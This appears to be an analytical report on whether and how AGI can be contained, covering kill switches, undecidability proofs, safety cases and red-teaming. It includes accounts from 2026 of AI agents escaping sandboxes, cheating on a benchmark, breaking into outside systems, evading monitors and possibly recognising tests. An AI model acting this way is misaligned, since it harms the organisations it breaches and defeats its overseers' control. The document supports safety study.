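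An AGI that outperformed its keepers might have good grounds for both. The model also assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human, whereas containment is for a system whose goals its keepers do not know. A system with other goals would gain nothing by waiting for a human to judge whether its action was good for people. The game is a useful argument for building AI that stays uncertain about what people want, but it gives no reason to remove the power switch from a machine that may lack that uncertainty.

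### Kill switches in late 2026

Refineries and chemical plants have long had equipment that halts a process when it detects dangerous conditions. In 2026 politicians and AI companies took up the same idea under the name "kill switch", but they mostly mean software. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported that there is no red button for today's strongest AI, because it runs across many computers and "there's no single plug to pull".

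OpenAI overhauled its emergency procedures after its AI agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI monitor now reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. After an alert, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like Hastings-Woodhouse's first halt, this rule makes stopping the default. But the company eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases, which would be faster and would no longer depend on a person.

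Anthropic has concentrated on detection. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, describes testing its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios, the monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. These results suggest that the main weakness may be knowing when to shut a system down. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials that an AI agent needs and can stop anything from a single request to a whole company's account. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a control built into hardware, using chips that would not run without a valid licence. Today's versions of this mechanism would need strengthening against attack, and the countries with access to such chips would have to agree to put it in all the most advanced ones.

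The AI Kill Switch Act would make some of this compulsory. Two members of Congress introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Large AI companies would have to be able to suspend or shut down their models. Regulators would also consider requiring gentler steps, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after a serious incident, and a company that defied the order could be fined up to $20 million a day. An appeal to the secretary would not delay the order.

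The bill might not cover a defence project at all. It applies to companies that offer AI to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it, though the secretary could revise that definition and would have to consider national security when doing so. According to its sponsor, on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill also would not cover models whose weights anyone can download.

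Other governments have moved more slowly or not at all. California's governor ordered a study in September and has named four experts to advise on it (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). The order does not yet require a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). The British government rejected calls for a kill switch the same month, according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026).

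Officials who want to cut the power may lack a quick way to do it. Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses to an AI that has escaped its operator's control, from monitoring up to disconnecting a building from the electricity grid. Disconnection comes last because it is the least precise and most costly. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power fast enough. Someone would first have to find the hardware and deal with its backup power supply. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

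A defence sponsor that kept its AGI on a single isolated site would avoid most of these difficulties. It would know where the machine was, control the generators and need no court order to switch off its own computers. Feldgoise and colleagues stress that the people able to carry out a shutdown are often not the people who built the AI, but the sponsor could put both groups under one command. As long as the AGI is still on the site, the third safeguard is much stronger there than anything now available for commercial AI.

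### After the AI has spread

If the AGI has already spread to computers around the world, the choices are far worse. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice against an AI that threatened humanity.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single explosion produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Ordinary building materials would shield many computers, and nobody can know without trying it how many would survive. The pulses would also wreck the power grids that people depend on, and other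 nuclear states might mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

Shutting down the global internet would be less destructive but enormously harmful. The shutdown would probably be incomplete, because the network has many alternative routes and private connections. At best it would contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it by other means without the internet to help them coordinate. The last option is to release specialised AI to compete with the rogue system for computing power or to hunt it down. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other options, but it remains highly speculative, and people might lose control of the specialised AI as well.

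Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres, so these findings do not count against physical shutdown at one site. They describe the measures left if people shut the site down too late. In the earlier arithmetic, the loss from stopping the system has by then risen from the value of one machine to the damage from a nuclear pulse or a worldwide loss of communications, and the chance of success has fallen. A sponsor that waits for near-certainty before destroying a 1,000-unit asset may find that the next available measure does almost as much damage as the disaster.

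Vermeer concludes that prevention matters most, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, since action by one country alone is unlikely to be enough. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper more bluntly in *Import AI 436*, writing that people should never get into this fight because at present they could expect to lose it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to cause human extinction, wants the world to prepare an "Off Switch". In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its governance team defines this as the technical, legal and institutional means for the world to halt dangerous AI development on demand. The team accepts that a US national project would be better able to impose safeguards centrally and stop AI from spreading, but still rates the risk of losing control as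 high. A switch at one site cannot stop a rival's project, and the team expects an American race for AGI to encourage rivals to build AGI too.

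## Whether containment can be guaranteed, and up to what level of ability

Several writers have argued that nobody can prove in advance that an AGI would stay contained. With such a proof, how quickly people could reach a power switch would matter less. Most of the writers' arguments concern a more demanding aim than a defence project would need to adopt, but they still limit what such a project could honestly promise.

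### A system that leaks nothing

The philosopher David Chalmers considered an ideal he called the leakproof singularity. People would create AI inside a simulated world designed to let nothing leak out, and study what developed there. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof version is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI is of no use or interest to people unless they can at least observe it, and observing it passes information from its world into theirs. What they learn may influence their decision about whether to give the AI more access.

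This argument is sound, but it rules out only perfect isolation. Information can leak without the AI escaping, and some leaks are far larger than others. Researchers who leave an AI running overnight and check only whether it passed a test receive a single bit, while those who read a long design receive millions. In *The Singularity*, his reply to 26 commentaries on an earlier article, Chalmers makes a similar distinction when discussing whether our universe might be a simulation. Its creators might run millions of simulations at once and collect only statistics at the end, and he thinks the simulations they never watched could pose little danger to them.

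Chalmers also thought the ideal worth approximating. He expected confinement to fail against a superintelligence that tried to escape, but thought it reasonable to hope that people could at first observe early systems without giving them control over anything outside. If a system seemed benign, its makers could allow it limited communication and later more freedom, though they would need some way of telling whether it was benign.

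### Why no test can recognise every harmful program

The best-known mathematical argument against containment concerns that kind of test. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) assume that people have already written a perfect set of control rules in a programming language, and prove that even this would not guarantee that a superintelligence harmed nobody.

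Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. A program that adds two numbers stops at once, while one that counts upwards with no instruction to stop runs forever. Running the program is not enough to find out, because one that is still going after a year might stop the next day.

Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Suppose someone had a tester that was always right. A programmer could write a program that ran the tester on its own text and then did the opposite of the prediction, running forever if the prediction was "stops" and stopping if it was "runs forever". The tester would be wrong about that program, so a tester that is always right cannot exist.

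Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result from stopping to harm:

1. Suppose someone has a perfect harm test, which reads any program and always answers correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program P. On its own, P only calculates, so it harms nobody.
3. Write a new program that runs P and, if P ever finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program is harmful if P stops and harmless if P runs forever. The harm test's answer about the new program therefore also reveals whether P stops.
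5. This works for every P, so a perfect harm test would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can solve it, there is no perfect harm test.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that such a test would have to judge. The program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe only if no such number exists. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which had been neither proved nor disproved when the paper was written in November 2026. Mathematicians have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception, but a larger one could still exist.

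A sponsor could not get a perfect harm test by asking one superintelligence to examine another. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that an intelligent machine is still a physical device. As far as physicists know, it could not compute anything that an ordinary computer could not compute with enough time and memory.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a test that works for all programs, whereas a sponsor would need to check only one AGI. Proof can be easy for a particular program, such as one that only prints "hello" and stops. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result but note that it applies to an *arbitrary* AI. They propose building systems from parts with proven properties, so that the whole has those properties too, and requiring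 every system to stop after a limited number of steps.

If a system always stops, people can in principle check it by trying every possible input, but anything like a language model has far too many inputs to try. A message of 125 characters, at eight bits each, takes up 1,000 bits, which allows about 10³⁰¹ different messages. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to check each answer as it appears and replace any bad one with a harmless answer prepared in advance. They consider the main difficulty to be recognising bad answers reliably, which is the reviewers' job in a containment scheme.

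The guarantee that a system will stop is also easy to lose. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word, but if another program keeps calling it in a loop, the combined system may run forever. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that ends the loop. The AGI in the 2022 forum comment would stop simply because its power is cut after each answer.

Every real computer has limited memory, which makes the question answerable in principle, but Pérez-Acle's results show that answering it may take too long to be practical. A machine with *m* bits of memory can be in 2*ᵐ* different states, and a checker that is always right may need a number of steps of that order. A time limit on the program also makes the question answerable, but for some programs an infallible checker would take about as long as running them to the limit.

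Most programs are much easier to judge. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching each one for eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but watching for 128 steps missed none at any length. The hard cases are programs written to defeat the checker. An AGI may turn out to be one of them, which is why people contain it. Random programs of at most 24 instructions are a poor guide to an AGI, and Pérez-Acle does not offer them as one.

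The theorem applies much less to air gaps and power switches, because neither depends on predicting what a program will do. Keeping a computer off all networks blocks its harmless messages along with its harmful ones. Alfonseca and colleagues would not count this as containment, since they call a machine containable only if some procedure stops it when it would do harm *and lets it act otherwise*. They proved that no procedure can always make that distinction, which does not show that a machine can get out of a locked building. They mention complete isolation mainly to point out that it would give up the benefits of superintelligence.

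Manual transfer is more exposed because, if an AGI writes software that the sponsor wants to run elsewhere, no procedure can correctly sort every such program into safe and unsafe. To stay safe, reviewers can approve only programs simple enough to check. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can work this way without ever admitting a forbidden program, provided it may also reject some safe ones. The 2022 commenter's rule against plans that nobody understands similarly accepts the loss of some safe plans to keep out unsafe ones, but it comes without a proof.

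Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that a phone app will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that anyone could be as confident about a superintelligence. This worry is reasonable, but it depends on what a superintelligence would be like, which the theorem does not address.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

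Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued for years that no method will let people control sufficiently advanced AI. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he complains that researchers have assumed the problem is solvable although nobody has shown that it is. He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and describes restrictions on a system's surroundings as "at best temporary safety measures". He thinks people can hope for safer AI but never completely safe AI, and that safer AI is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

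Studying the worst case makes sense when looking for a complete solution, since a method that could contain a self-improving superintelligence could presumably contain anything weaker. But a method that fails against a superintelligence may still contain a system about as capable as its keepers. Yampolskiy leaves the easier cases to later work and agrees that people can fully verify a simple program, such as one that plays noughts and crosses.

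He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who distinguishes between calling something impossible because there is a mathematical proof and calling it impossible because "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy wants proofs where he can get them. The undecidability theorem is one, but nobody has a comparable proof that a superintelligence would escape from every possible box. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, defines "uncontainability" as the inability to prevent harm by recognising a superintelligence's intent ahead of time, which is also a limit on prediction.

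The hardest part of Yampolskiy's case to accept is his claim that, where human extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". A measure that cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 5% would leave a terrible risk, but would still be well worth having. His work on containment seems to recognise this. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) proposed a confinement protocol that "might delay" the harm while letting people benefit from the system, and he also co-wrote *The AGI Containment Problem* with two others.

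According to Chalmers, Yampolskiy would never release a contained AI, even if people had reason to believe it was benign. Chalmers is not sure he agrees, because he expects somebody to build an unconfined system eventually and would prefer the first one to be benign. If the keepers never intend to release the system, the barriers have to last for as long as it exists, whereas if they are containing it for study, the barriers need to last only until the study is finished.

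### Critics of the contest between AI and people

Other critics, including Pittman and Soboleski (2018) in *A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment*, think containment researchers misunderstand the problem. They object that these researchers view danger in human terms, treat conflict as inevitable and look for an outcome in which people win and the AI loses. They cite Nicholas Agar's argument that anyone able to build a superintelligent machine will be equally able to deal with the problems it causes, and that society will get better at this as AI becomes common. They propose describing containment as a set of relationships among three agents: humans, AGI and the digital world that both inhabit.

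The complaint about human terms is partly fair. An AGI could do great damage by mistake, and guards expecting an enemy might not notice the mistake. But containment is meant for systems whose goals are unknown, so the case for it does not depend on the AGI being hostile. Agar's argument is less convincing, because people can build things they do not understand. Developers train today's models instead of programming their behaviour directly, and often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. The three-agent scheme may help researchers use terms consistently, but it offers no evidence about whether containment would work.

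*Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby, 2018), a later paper of more practical use to a sponsor, warns that safeguards developed separately may leave gaps between them. A defence project could easily have one department responsible for the network, another for the reviewers and a third for the power supply. Each might do its own job well while no one is responsible for the whole.

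### Containing only the early systems

Few defenders of containment claim that it would hold a superintelligence. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes confinement as a tool for testing systems and developing other kinds of safety, not as an ideal long-term solution. *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely*, the 2014 forum post, makes a similarly limited claim when it compares early AGIs to the first nuclear reactor. Its author knew of the argument that a sufficiently persuasive superintelligence could get past any security, but did not expect the first AGIs to be that capable.

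Readers of the post disagreed about how wide this range would be. One imagined a hive of rather unintelligent bees that managed to build an artificial bee, which would still be far less intelligent than the hive. By the same reasoning, an AGI as clever as one engineer would be no match for the thousands of people and the software that had produced it. Another reader saw nothing special about human intelligence, and thought a method powerful enough to bring a machine to that level would probably take it much further, and perhaps quickly.

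These views are compatible. One AGI at the level of a good engineer might be easy to contain, but ten thousand copies, each working much faster than a person, would amount to a rival organisation. The width of the range therefore depends partly on how many copies the sponsor runs and how much computing power it gives them. A sponsor could limit both to stay within the range, but would get less work out of the system.

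The reactor comparison also reveals a weakness in the defence. The physicists who built the first reactor in Chicago could count neutrons as they added material and calculate how close they were to a self-sustaining chain reaction. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for an AGI, and a large budget would not necessarily make up for the lack of one. When the post's author suggested that a well-funded project would proceed safely, a reader answered that the *Challenger* space shuttle and the Chernobyl power station had been well-funded too.

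### Recognising a system that has passed the range

Alfonseca and colleagues think people "may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". They rely on Rice's theorem, which generalises the halting result by showing that no method can determine for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property. Fox replies that the theorem does not in general rule out deciding whether a machine has a trait such as being intelligent or contained. Even if Alfonseca and colleagues are right, developers need good evidence about the machine they are building, rather than a method that works for every conceivable machine.

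Anyone judging whether containment still holds would have to look for specific abilities, because a system can be far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others. Today's AI already out-argues elite debaters in experiments and can break into some well-secured test networks, but it still falls short of experts at much of their ordinary work. A reviewer's judgement and an air gap might therefore stop being reliable at different times, possibly before anyone agreed that the system was an AGI.

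It is easier to show that a system has passed the range than to show that it has not. If an AGI does something its keepers thought was beyond it, they know it has passed the range. If it fails a test, it may lack the ability, but the testers may also have asked badly, or the system may have had a reason to underperform. Pérez-Acle found the same imbalance in programs, where observation can prove that a rule has been broken but can never prove that every safe program will follow it.

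*The AGI Containment Problem* warns that testing an AGI may itself be dangerous. The first AGI of human ability may also come as a surprise, so a careful team would want barriers strong enough for a more capable system than the one it expects.

Even a good test could come too late. One reader of the 2014 post argued that if people stop to examine a self-improving AI very often, they will never get it to human level in a reasonable time, but if they examine it rarely, they will miss the moment it passes that level. Suppose a project tests its system every 30 days and trusts its barriers to hold a system up to twice as able as the current one. If ability doubles every 120 days, the project will have about four chances to notice before the system reaches that limit, but if ability doubles every week, the system will be about twenty times as able by the next test.

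The dilemma is less severe for a model whose weights stay fixed while people use it, like Microsoft's isolated GPT-4. Such a model becomes more capable only when someone gives it better tools, more computing power or new instructions, or replaces it with a newly trained version. The project can test it after each change. But a single training run might produce a large jump in ability, and nobody can test the new version until it is at least partly trained.

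Chalmers suggested that it might be time to decide whether to go further when the systems begin to design others as intelligent as themselves. This sign is more useful than a vague threshold for superintelligence because people could look for it in the project's work. It might still be hard to date if the AGI took over the research one task at a time. If the keepers then disliked what they saw, Chalmers thought they could leave the system in isolation. He worried that switching off conscious AIs would amount to genocide, and suggested running their simulated world more slowly instead. Slowing the system down would also give the people outside more time to study it between advances.

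## How containment is tested, and what tests and failures have shown

Nobody can prove in advance that an AGI will stay contained, so a sponsor has to judge its containment scheme in other ways. Safety engineers list what could go wrong with each part, write out the argument that the whole is safe enough, or pay people to attack it. These methods come from fields where the danger is a worn valve or a human thief. They work less well against an AGI that may understand the safeguards better than the people who designed them.

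### Listing what could fail

In failure mode and effects analysis, an engineer lists each way that each component of a system could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. For a containment site, the list might include a cable someone forgot to remove, a reviewer who approves a harmful plan, and a backup generator that keeps the computers running after a guard cuts the main supply.

Many firms then score each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its likelihood and how hard it is to detect, and multiply the three scores. The generator might get 10, 2 and 2, which makes 40, because a simple drill would reveal the problem. The reviewer's mistake might get 10, 5 and 8, which makes 400, because people may discover it only after they have built what the AGI proposed. These scores are judgements, so 400 doesn't mean ten times the risk of 40, but firms can use them to decide which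 failures to address first.

The method is good at finding single parts whose failure nothing else would catch, but poor at finding combinations of failures. A site with 100 components that can each fail in five ways has 500 possible failures, 124,750 pairs of failures and more than 20 million groups of three, which is too many to check by hand. After its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI warned that AI agents can combine weaknesses into routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

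Factory components also fail by chance, whereas an AGI with a reason to escape could look for failures the analysts had not listed. A sponsor can use the analysis to check whether it has dealt with the listed failures, but the unlisted ones may matter more if the AGI is more capable than the analysts.

### When barriers fail together

The usual defence against unforeseen failures is to have several barriers. Suppose three barriers stand between an AGI and some harm, and each fails once in 100 trials. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail in the same trial is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. With one trial a day, that is about one failure every 2,700 years.

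If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three at once, that cause strikes in 0.1 × 0.01 of trials, or one in 1,000. The chance of all three failing for separate reasons adds less than one in a million (0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009), so the total is still about one in 1,000. The average wait for all three to fail drops from 2,700 years to less than three.

Adding barriers hardly helps if the shared cause disables them too. A fourth would cut the chance of all the barriers failing independently to one in 100 million, but the total chance of failure would stay at about one in 1,000. The same would be true of the eight layers that RAND requires at its highest security level. Halving the shared fraction would help more, cutting the total to about one in 2,000. Over 1,000 attempts, an AGI would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once if the true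 figure were one in 1,000, compared with 0.1% if it were one in a million.

These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody seems to have measured the shared fraction for an AI site. But shared causes are easy to find. The people who review the AGI's answers may work the same night shift as the people who guard the switch and have heard the same reassuring briefing. One supplier may have made both the network equipment and the alarms that monitor it. If the project uses AI to check the AGI's work, the checker may come from the same family of models and miss the same errors. A commander with a deadline may relax several rules in the same week.

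Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. The same outside partner had built all the tests, so they depended on one supplier's settings and were not separate precautions.

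The mistake was also hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. In August it found the fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Multiplying the figures also assumes that each barrier would stop the same harm, but the three safeguards in this proposal mostly stop different harms. If a reviewer passes on dangerous advice, the air gap does nothing, and the power switch helps only if someone recognises the danger before people act on the advice. The sponsor has closer to one barrier than three against that harm, so the chance of failure is nearer one in 100 than one in a million. The scheme's advantage is that an air gap, a human reviewer and a power switch probably share fewer causes of failure than three programs on the same servers.

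OpenAI drew a similar lesson from its July incident, concluding that each security aim needs several overlapping, independent controls and that nobody should assume any one of them is fully robust. Its own controls had not been independent enough. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

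### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British law has required one for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people. The operator must make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it. For an AGI, the main claim might be that this model, on this site and under these rules, will not cause a catastrophe in the next three months. Each supporting claim, such as that no copy of the model exists elsewhere, needs its own evidence.

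Writing the argument out shows which step is weakest and when the argument stops applying. If the project adds a tool or trains a new version, somebody has to check which claims still hold. But a long argument can be weaker than it looks. If it needs eight independent steps, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all eight are right is about 66%.

AI companies have begun to write something like safety cases. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. The forum post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* called it the first time a developer had made "something like a safety case for a model". Anthropic now publishes such reports regularly. By August 2026 it had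 raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report.

The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims. Several are about the models themselves, for instance that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to be both pervasive and undetected. Others are about what would happen if Anthropic were wrong. The claims support one another to some extent, so their probabilities cannot simply be multiplied as if the claims were independent.

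Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model had severe, undiscovered misalignment throughout. A containment scheme has to be convincing in exactly that case. Anthropic also lists ways the whole argument might fail. Models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities might change suddenly as they grow, and they might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

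METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk in July had probably been low. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

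This makes the argument hard to reuse for an AGI. A safety case that depends on a model being too weak to do much harm gets weaker with every improvement to the model, and an AGI would not be weak in that way. Safeguards would have to provide the protection that limited ability provides now. METR was also less sure than Anthropic about how capable current models were. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

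A safety case can also rest on a safeguard that isn't working. The blogger at ai.rud.is noted that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, which it had not noticed at the time, and had revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk for that period. The original argument may have been sound, but nobody had checked that the classifier was working.

### Hiring people to attack it

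A sponsor can also hire adversaries, often called a red team, to play the part of the AGI and try to get past the safeguards. A successful attempt proves that a safeguard can fail, but an unsuccessful one is weaker evidence that the safeguards work than the sponsor may think.

A barrier that fails on average once in 100 trials has a 37% chance of passing 100 trials in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰). To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100, the sponsor needs about 300 trials without a failure. Showing directly that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million. Nobody could stage that many serious attacks on a guarded building, so people test each barrier separately and multiply the failure rates, which again assumes that the barriers fail independently.

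The calculation also assumes that the attackers in the trials are as capable as the real adversary. A site that withstands expert human attackers may still fail against a much more capable AI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI and got past its monitoring with modest effort. METR thought a current model would find this very hard, because monitors would also see it planning.

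Another AI is the closest available substitute for a more capable adversary. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range. AISI then spent five months building a much harder one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had compromised the range without human help in every run they completed.

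*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

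The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The range simulated a company's network, so the result doesn't show whether a model could cross an air gap.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose designers had considered the likely threats, had the security design reviewed and left no deliberate way in. The models still found weaknesses, even though experts had looked for them. A defence project should therefore be wary of relying on software barriers between the parts of an isolated site, however carefully its engineers have reviewed them. Testing those barriers with the strongest available AI would be better than testing them only with people, though it would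 not show what the next model could do.

### Systems that recognise a test

A system may behave well only because it knows it is being tested. AISI and Anthropic have debated this point over a July 2026 AISI test of hacking ability, run with internet access deliberately on, in which some agents took harmful action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122 across several models. Nine of them were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

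Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models realised someone was evaluating them. The good behaviour may continue in real use if training produced it, but may not if the models recognised the test. A sponsor could not tell which explanation was right by repeating the same test.

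Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. In Anthropic's four earlier incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation when it was really on the internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would otherwise refuse. A contained AGI that has seen many staged escapes and false emergencies may treat a real one as another exercise, which is a reason to be careful with them.

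Some parts of containment can be tested regardless of what the AGI believes. An electrician can check that every power supply goes off when a guard pulls the switches, and an inspector can look for cables and wireless parts. The AGI's good behaviour can hardly affect the results, although an inspector can still miss something. Reviewers of the AGI's plans are harder to test because the sponsor has to write flawed plans for the test itself, and the AGI may produce subtler flaws.

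### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

The most informative failure so far happened during routine testing. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it did not intend to release. It ran them in sandboxes meant to isolate them from the internet, with some safeguards off so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. The models got out through previously unknown flaws in a software service that they could use and that had internet access.

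The agents were trying to cheat on their test, and they broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
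|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | A team notices instances of this at around the same time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm | Staff trace it to a hacking test, and those on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out the shared service, and another alarm follows | OpenAI takes the service offline, rebuilds it and blocks the known flaws |
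| 7–8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Tests had resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None yet |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an AI agent | OpenAI asks the next day whether the break-in has affected its own data |
| 19 July | Another alarm goes off | OpenAI investigates and begins stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | It tells Hugging Face and then the public |

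The agents regained access to the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI detected the suspicious activity 11 days later, on 19 July. This was 54 days after agents first reached the internet and 22 days after the alarm of 27 June. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, without knowing whose model was responsible.

The decision on 27 June seems the most important part of the incident for physical shutdown. The monitoring worked, and the responders correctly connected the alarm to a particular test. They could have stopped the test but were advised that they did not have to. After the second alarm, the team fixed the flaws it knew about and the tests resumed two days later, although the leaders of the response had not understood that agents were communicating with one another. Checkpoints like those Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, where work stops unless a board votes to continue, would have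 required somebody to argue for restarting.

OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but it has published little about what the people on call were thinking. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong commentary, criticises the company's technical report for containing essentially no reasoning from its employees. Without that reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the staff lacked information, lacked authority or misjudged the danger, and each would need a different remedy.

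Stopping the model also took time. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving that family of research models and locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It found one more little-used version running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alarm, even though it owned or rented the computers and had good reason to hurry. A sponsor that wanted to destroy an AGI would first need a better inventory of its models than OpenAI had.

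The environment was a set of software sandboxes in the cloud that could reach machines on the internet through the shared service, so it was not air-gapped. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher formerly at Meta, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI probably should have found a way to air-gap the tests, though he did not know the details of its setup. The incident is strong evidence that current models can defeat software isolation that a leading company had tested and trusted. It is not evidence that they can cross a real air gap, and it did not test a human reviewer or a power switch. If anything, it supports using a physical gap, since the agents needed a connection to other machines.

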